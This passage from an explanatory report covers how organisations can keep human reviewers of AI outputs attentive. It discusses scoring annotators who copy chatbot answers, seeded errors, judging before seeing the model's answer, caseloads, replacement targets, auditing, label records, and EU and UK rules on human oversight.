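5. It picks another question from the same group that the colleague answered. She loses a point if her answer to the first question agrees with the colleague's answer to the second.
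6. It repeats this for all her questions, averages her points within each group, and weights each group by its share of all the questions.

On questions where the AI chose A, an annotator who copies the AI always answers A. If her colleagues are honest, they choose A on 68% of these questions, so she gains a point 68% of the time in step 4 and loses one 68% of the time in step 5, for an expected score of zero. If her colleagues copy too, both figures are 100% and she still scores zero.

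An honest annotator also agrees with an honest colleague on 68% of questions. But her answers vary within the group, so she matches the colleague's answer to a different question only 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves her with about 12 points.

| | Agreement alone | Correlated agreement | Conditioned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest annotator, honest colleague | 68 | 18 | 12 |
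| Copier, honest colleague | 68 | 18 | 0 |
| Copier, copying colleague | 100 | 50 | 0 |

An annotator who copies half of her answers and works out the rest would score about 6 points when paired with an honest colleague, so each answer she works out herself adds to her score.

### When the conditioned score works

The zero is exact in this example because the organisation knows what the AI told the copiers. Usually it has to guess, because annotators may use different chatbots and a chatbot does not always give the same answer twice.

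Zhang and colleagues need two strong assumptions to rule out every form of cheating. Once the organisation's AI answer is known, an annotator's AI answer must reveal almost nothing more about the truth. It must also reveal almost nothing more about other annotators' AI answers, even when the truth is also known.

A weaker assumption is enough for annotators who copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly. It requires that, among questions with the same AI answer, two honest answers are more closely related than two copied answers, or than one copied and one honest answer. It doesn't cover more elaborate cheating, such as working out an answer and then blending it with the AI's.

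Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions with five language models and two sets of human labels. One set contained 3,459 social media comments that workers had rated for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and the other contained 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. The strong assumptions generally failed because two answers from the same model remained related even after the researchers accounted for a third answer. The weaker assumption generally held when the organisation's AI was the same model that the cheaters used.

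They then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters, who either copied GPT-4, answered at random, or usually gave the most common label. The figures show how often a real worker outscored a cheater, where 50% is chance.

| | Correlated agreement | Conditioned version |
|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 84% | 85% |
| Offensiveness | 92% | 94% |
| Toxicity | 89% | 91% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 70% | 85% |

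The improvement is small for the comments and large for the comparisons, where the conditioned method was also more consistent. In the worst tenth of trials, the older method did no better than 43%, compared with 77% for the conditioned one.

Having the AI's answers to only half of the questions was nearly always enough to beat the older method. If an organisation does not know which AI its annotators use, it can calculate the score with several AIs and keep each annotator's lowest score.

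The tests measured whether the score can identify cheaters, and nobody's pay depended on it. The models tested are old, which matters because the method relies on people seeing something that the AI does not. Zhang and colleagues warn that the score could reward the wrong patterns if AI becomes much better than people at the task. It also has little advantage over ordinary statistical methods when there are few copiers or each uses a different AI, since those methods can then pick them out as unusual.

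With pre-labels, the organisation knows exactly what each annotator saw, so copying scores zero on average. But if the pre-labels are very accurate, careful work scores little more. On yes-or-no labels, an annotator who never makes a mistake, and whose colleagues never do either, scores 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's error rate. That is 18 points out of 100 when the model errs 10% of the time, and 0.2 when it errs 0.1% of the time. At the lower rate, she would gain about two points net over 1,000 items, and roughly one copier in eight would do as well by luck. The method therefore suits preference ratings, on which people and models often differ, much better than it suits checking a model that is nearly always right.

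### Seeded errors that annotators recognise

An annotator who can spot seeded errors at a glance will correct those, collect the full bonus and ignore everything else. If she can only partly tell which items are seeded, her effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely she thinks it is to be seeded. With a $16 bonus, her effort is 0.8 if she puts that chance at 5%, but falls to 0.16 if the item looks ordinary enough that she puts it at 1%.

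Yin and colleagues point out that reusing the model's own past mistakes helps here too, because they don't look artificial. But a very accurate model has made few mistakes to reuse, and those from an older version may be of a kind that the current one no longer makes. Altering correct outputs is easier to do in large numbers. If the output is a figure, the change has to be too large for a careful annotator to dismiss as rounding but too small to stand out.

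A seeded error need not resemble a real one in every way if finding it takes the same work. In proofreading, most of the effort goes into reading closely enough to notice a mistake, and correcting it is quick. A proofreader still has to read the page to find a seeded mistake that is unusually easy to correct.

### When false flags cost nothing

In Yin and colleagues' model, annotators never spoil a right answer, but real annotators sometimes do, and paying a bonus only for catching errors encourages it. Suppose annotators earn the bonus for rejecting a seeded error and don't have to supply the right answer. An annotator who rejects 1,000 items without reading them catches all 50 seeded errors and earns $800. A careful annotator earns $640 and spends $320 worth of effort.

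When the model's answer is an emissions figure, requiring annotators who reject it to supply the right one makes them check, because they have to read the table to find it. The requirement does not help with yes-or-no labels, where rejecting one answer gives the other.

The employer can instead deduct something for each false flag. If a miss does eight times as much harm as a false flag, the deduction should be an eighth of the bonus, or $2. When an annotator thinks an item has a one-in-nine chance of being a seeded error, her expected gain and expected loss from objecting are both $1.78, so she objects whenever the chance is above about 11%. Rejecting everything would now earn her $800 in bonuses and cost her about $1,900 in deductions.

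That is the same threshold as in the earlier example of a reviewer whose misses are always discovered. The employer reaches it without discovering every miss, because it knows about every seeded error that she catches. If the employer kept the deduction but dropped the bonus, it would again have only an ordinary target for false flags.

### What annotators need to know and what they can lose

Yin and colleagues ask employers to pay fair wages and be open about how such schemes work. Openness also benefits the employer, because annotators who don't know about the bonus have no reason to change what they do. Yin and colleagues' formula assumes that annotators know how many errors are seeded and what each is worth. The employer can announce both figures without revealing which items are seeded.

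The share of seeded errors affects how predictable an annotator's income is. Over 1,000 items, 50 seeded errors worth $16 each provide the same average incentive as five worth $160 each, and five are much less work to prepare. An annotator usually earns $640 either way, but one unlucky miss would cost her 2.5% of that with 50 errors and 25% with five. Either loss is easier to accept if her base pay is already a reasonable wage for careful work.

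Participants with the targeted bonus also reported a heavier mental load and finished fewer photographs, so an employer that adds such a bonus without lowering its hourly quota is making incompatible demands. *When Thinking Pays Off* recommends giving workers a say in how much strain to accept for greater accuracy.

If scores are based on colleagues' answers, an annotator whose honest preferences have nothing in common with theirs would score zero, the same as a copier, even though she may be the person whose opinion the developer most needs. In Zhang and colleagues' test on chatbot comparisons, some of the original workers scored below the average cheater. Some of them may have been cheating, and others may have been given harder questions. Withholding pay from everyone with a low score would punish both groups, so it would be fairer to use the score to decide whose work to examine first.

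## Redesigning the review task and the organisation's targets

A bonus for careful checking achieves little if the reviewer has already seen the model's answer and has two minutes for a file that needs ten. A manager can change both conditions without altering anyone's pay. The task is the easier place to start because she can usually redesign it within her own team, whereas new targets tend to need her superiors' agreement.

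### Recording a judgement first

The reviewer reads the file and records her own answer before the software shows her the model's. If the answers match, the item is finished; otherwise, somebody has to settle which is right. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this order because it prevents anchoring and leaves a record for later analysis. The organisation can use that record to find cases where a reviewer gave up the right answer for the model's wrong one.

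The evidence is mostly indirect. In the experiment on vaccine discussions, groups that saw GPT-4's themes agreed with about twice as many of them as groups that worked alone, so hiding the model's answer clearly preserves independent judgements. It is less certain how well reviewers hold to those judgements once they see the answer. The pathologists had made their own estimates at least two weeks before they saw the AI's, and the AI's figures still influenced them. Reviewers may find it harder to abandon an answer they recorded only a minute earlier.

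Judging first is slow, and it creates many disagreements. In the earlier blind-review example, reviewers working alone would have disagreed with the model on at least 225 of 1,000 items, of which 35 were real errors. At ten minutes each, settling these disagreements would take about 37 hours. A manager may therefore want full first judgements only on a sample, or on the items where a missed error would do the most harm. For the rest, the reviewer could first record one decisive fact, such as the currency of an insurance claim. Before reading a long output such as a code change, she could write down what a correct version must do.

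Asking reviewers to answer before they see the model's output fails if they must also settle any disagreement with it, because the quickest way to avoid that work is to enter what they expect the model to say. A colleague should settle disagreements instead, and the reviewers' first answers should not count towards anyone's performance figures.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting people decide whether and when to see the AI's answer. This is gentler but probably weaker, because participants in the film experiments who had this choice still consulted the AI on most questions.

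### Making agreement as laborious as objection

In the emissions experiment, annotators who had to type in a correct figure objected less often and missed more errors. An organisation can remove that burden by letting the reviewer flag an item and pass it to a colleague, who finds the right value.

In the earlier calculation, this reduces K, the burden on the reviewer of objecting, almost to zero. If 5% of misses are discovered, her threshold for objecting falls from 80% to 67%. Had objecting been more laborious (K = 0.6), the threshold would have fallen from 107% to 67%. She will now report the errors she is sure of, but will still let through many that she only suspects.

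Making flagging easier also produces more false flags, as it did in the experiment, and somebody has to deal with them. Asking the reviewer to mark the line in the file that contradicts the output would discourage careless flags, since she would have to open the file to find the line.

The organisation can also make accepting an output harder by asking reviewers to mark the line that supports it. Kasneci and Kasneci go further and recommend interfaces in which verifying an output is easier than accepting it. They also recommend a field where people justify important decisions in their own words. If each approval takes 15 seconds longer, 5,000 approvals take about 21 hours longer. A free-text box is a weaker check than a marked line, because reviewers in a hurry will paste the same justification into every box, whereas software can compare a marked line with the output.

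Passing items to a colleague stops helping if the colleague sends them back with questions, or if a team leader starts to count "unnecessary referrals" by reviewer. Either one discourages reviewers from objecting again.

### Sending reviewers the likeliest errors

Suppose 250 of a week's 5,000 outputs are wrong, and the organisation can identify 1,000 high-risk outputs that include 175 of the errors. If reviewers examine only those 1,000 and catch 80% of the errors, they find 140. If they spread the same hours over all 5,000 and catch half, they find 125. Each high-risk output is also 3.5 times as likely to be wrong as the average output, which gives reviewers more reason to look for errors.

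People seem to prefer checking selectively. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades and on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

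A ranking based on the model's own confidence will miss its confident errors. If the ranking is based on past corrections instead, it will miss any type of error that reviewers have never caught, and nobody will discover this because nobody reviews those items. Reviewers should therefore also receive a random sample of the items that look safe. The manager should expect more interventions on the risky items and should not compare the new intervention rate with the old one.

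In hiring, reviewers can focus on the wrong applicants. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a manager who sees each applicant's automated score as red, amber or green. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. She is therefore least likely to give attention to the applicants who most need it, those the tool has wrongly scored red. The ICO often saw evidence of this pattern among employers with many applications.

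### Setting caseloads from measured checking time

To set a caseload, a manager can ask several reviewers to check a few hundred randomly chosen items with no quota, and record how long they take. Some items should contain seeded errors, so that she can exclude the times of reviewers who were fast because they missed the errors.

She should base the quota on the average review time, not the typical one. Suppose 80% of items take two minutes, 15% take six and 5% take 22. The typical item takes two minutes, which would give a quota of 30 an hour, but the average is 3.6 minutes, which gives about 17. At 30 an hour, the 24 easy items take 48 minutes, leaving 12 minutes for six harder items that need an hour in total.

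Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises a case from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, in which advisers had the authority to override an automated system's classifications. Excessive workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and organisational pressure often prevented them from using it. The case does not show how much of this was due to workload alone, and experiments on time pressure have given conflicting results. Even so, a reviewer cannot check a file in two minutes if the check takes 22.

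Reviewing 17 items an hour instead of 30 takes about 80% more hours. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions, which would at least protect the items that matter most. But reviewers can meet a minimum by just leaving a file open until the time has passed. The measurements also go out of date when the model or the mix of items changes.

Long sessions are a separate problem. In Anthropic's coding study, testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks and moving people between assisted and unassisted work. Both are cheap enough to try before hiring anyone.

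### Replacing the targets

Redesigning the review task will not help much if the organisation keeps its old targets. The table lists common targets, the behaviour each one encourages, and a possible replacement for each.

| Old target | Behaviour it invites | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed per hour | Skimming, and avoiding objections that take time | Share of items that received their measured checking time |
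| A low intervention rate | Accepting known errors | Estimated misses per 1,000 approvals |
| Few false flags | Objecting only when almost certain | Misses and false flags combined, weighted by harm |
| Agreement with a supervisor who has seen the model's answer | Guessing what she will say | Agreement with right answers that someone established blind |
| Few appeals or complaints | Discouraging people from appealing | Share of upheld appeals that the organisation traced to their cause |
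| Hours saved by automation | Leaving errors undiscovered | Hours saved, minus hours spent repairing missed errors |

In the example of 1,000 outputs, the team's misses per 1,000 approvals rose from about 12 to 26 after its manager set targets, while overall accuracy improved. A score weighted by harm would also have shown the problem. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false flag, the score rose from 195 (10 misses × 10 + 95 false flags) to 266 (25 misses × 10 + 16 false flags). The manager has to choose the weight before she sees the results, because with a weight of two the same team would appear to have improved.

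The replacement metrics have weaknesses too. Misses per 1,000 approvals will fall if the model improves or if reviewers reject nearly everything, so the manager needs to read the figure alongside the false flags and the catch rate on seeded errors. Audits are too small to rank individual reviewers, so the figure should be reported by team. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any measure of oversight can lose its value once people work to improve their score. They add that records of reviewers' behaviour are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge performance.

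A manager who adds these measures but keeps the hourly quota has mostly added paperwork. The organisation has to drop the quota, and also stop using it to set the bonus of whoever manages her.

### Why a quota of objections would fail

If reviewers object too rarely, requiring a minimum number of objections can lead to false objections and unreported errors, because the number of errors each reviewer receives varies by chance. Suppose each reviewer checks 200 items a week, 5% of outputs are wrong, and the quota is ten objections. A reviewer will receive fewer than ten errors in about 45% of weeks, when even a perfect reviewer has to object to something correct to meet the quota. In about 42% of weeks she will receive more than ten, and she can meet the quota without reporting them all.

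A reviewer who must raise ten objections can meet the quota with ones that take little work, such as correcting commas, and leave the difficult errors alone. If the model improves, she will have to flag more correct work to reach ten.

A low objection rate can mean that reviewers aren't checking properly, but it can also mean that the model is good. It is therefore a reason to audit a reviewer's approvals rather than demand more objections. Compliance staff may still favour a quota of objections because it seems to prove that people are really reviewing.

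### Who measures the misses

A manager whose bonus depends on automation savings has a reason to prefer a small audit, easy seeded errors and a generous definition of a correct answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from the approval of an AI's output should oversee that output. The same reasoning applies to the people who audit the reviewers. These auditors could report to a quality or risk department, which would choose the samples and publish the results without the automation manager's approval.

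The case for using auditors from outside the review team rests on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments. The arrangement is also difficult in practice, because auditors from another department may not know the work well enough to recognise subtle errors, and borrowing experts from the review team brings back some of the pressure it was meant to remove. Auditors should not earn more for finding more misses, or they will start to count arguable cases as misses.

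### What to store with each label

If the organisation trains models on review decisions, "approved" is too little information. For each label it should store:

- the model's answer and version, and whether the reviewer saw the answer before judging, after judging or not at all
- her first judgement and her final one
- whether she opened the file, and how long she spent on it
- the pay rule and targets that applied to her at the time
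- whether the item was a seeded error, which must never enter the training data as a correct answer

These records let a training team exclude doubtful labels. In the earlier example, a reviewer monitored 10,000 outputs and opened 2,000 of them, and 4.2% of all the labels were wrong. If the team kept only the labels for outputs she opened, about 1% would be wrong, but the team would lose four fifths of its data.

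The team can also give some labels more weight. In the earlier example of a model that never converts foreign currency, suppose reviewers who saw its answer labelled 160 of the 200 foreign claims and got 64 right. Blind reviewers labelled the other 40 and got 36 right. Overall, 100 labels are right and 100 are wrong, so a new model has no clear pattern to learn. If each blind label counts three times, the right labels carry 61% of the weight. The team should choose such weights only after checking, on a sample, that the blind labels are more accurate.

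Time spent is the field most open to misuse. If reviewers believe managers will see it, they may pad their times, which would make the field useless for training. Replacing names with codes and giving only the training team access would reduce this risk.

### What the law requires

The EU's rules on human oversight do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amending regulation, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to July, postponed the rules, partly because technical standards were late. By October, only one of the standards had appeared, on quality management.

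Article 14 of the Act mainly covers how the maker designs a system. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the Act's oversight requirements are that people must be able to watch for anomalies, remain alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, and override or disregard them. In the Act's 2024 text, Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but neither article mentions caseloads, pay or performance targets, and neither requires a log of overrides with reasons.

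The UK's rules on fully automated decisions cover only those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that new provisions, which took effect on 5 February 2026, replaced a general ban on such decisions with a more permissive system of safeguards. A decision counts as fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

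The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the regulator's draft view of what "meaningfully" means. The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still change it, have the authority and discretion to do so, understand the system, and consider the relevant data. She should do this for every decision, not just in ad hoc spot checks, and the organisation should record how she was involved. The draft dates from March, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

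The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, is more practical. It calls for a manageable caseload, enough time, independent reviewers who can influence senior decisions, and a log of overrides with the reasons for them. One optional measure is "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful. The toolkit also calls for controls to stop reviewers' mistakes from affecting the AI's future decisions, which is a good legal reason to keep the label records described above.

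Neither the draft chapter nor the toolkit mentions reviewers' pay or performance targets. An older ICO blog post came closer, saying that reviewers must be "confident that they will not be penalised" for overriding the system, according to the Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). An intervention target like those described earlier would be hard to reconcile with this condition, although the ICO post is not legally binding. The post also said that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

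An organisation in the UK can also stop claiming that staff review each decision, and instead apply the safeguards for automated decisions, which include telling the people affected about the decision and letting them contest it. This is more honest than a review that is only a formality. But it may not correct many more errors if few people contest the decisions, and the plaintiffs say few appealed against naviHealth's.

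### A weekly plan for 5,000 items

Suppose a team reviews 5,000 items a week, of which 250 are wrong, and the manager wants the team to catch 80% of the errors, as it did before the old targets were introduced. At that standard, the team would flag about 675 items a week. The checking times are invented, and a real team would measure its own.

| Work | Items | Share of 5,000 | Minutes each | Hours |
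|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 5,000 | 100% | 3.6 | 300 |
| Correcting flagged items | 675 | 13.5% | 4 | 45 |
| Blind review | 100 | 2% | 9 | 15 |
| Settling differences from blind review | 24 | 0.5% | 10 | 4 |
| Preparing seeded errors | 100 | 2% | 6 | 10 |
| Reviewing seeded errors | 100 | 2% | 3.6 | 6 |
| Approval audit | 240 | 4.8% | 10 | 40 |
| **Total** | | | | **420** |

Measurement takes 75 of the 420 hours, or about 18%. If each person can review attentively for 30 hours a week, the work needs 14 people.

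The quality department draws the samples at random. It spreads the seeded errors across reviewers and times of day, which would show whether reviewers catch fewer of them late in a session, and the software removes any seeded errors that reviewers accept. The 100 items for blind review go through ordinary review and also to a second reviewer, and an adjudicator settles only those on which the two reviewers disagree. Sharing the blind work among all 14 people takes each of them about an hour a week. It also gives them regular practice without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for maintaining skills.

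One week's audit will find too few misses to act on, so the manager should combine four weeks of results. Over that time, the audit should find about 11 misses if reviewers catch 80% of errors and about 25 if they catch half. If reviewers catch few errors and check cases quickly, she should reduce caseloads. If they take their time but still miss one type of error, they probably need training or a document that their screen doesn't show.

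At the old quota of 30 items an hour, the same team would spend about 180 hours a week, including corrections, and miss 125 errors. The new plan takes 240 more hours and, if it works as intended, prevents 75 misses, or 3.2 hours per miss prevented. It saves time overall if a missed error takes ten hours to put right, as in Lijo's example, but not if it takes one hour.

For items that are not significant decisions about people, she could have reviewers examine only the riskiest 1,000 and a random 500 of the rest. If the risky items take six minutes each and the others three, ordinary review falls from 300 hours to 125. The team would miss about 53 more errors a week, so this version is better only if a missed error takes less than about 3.3 hours to fix.
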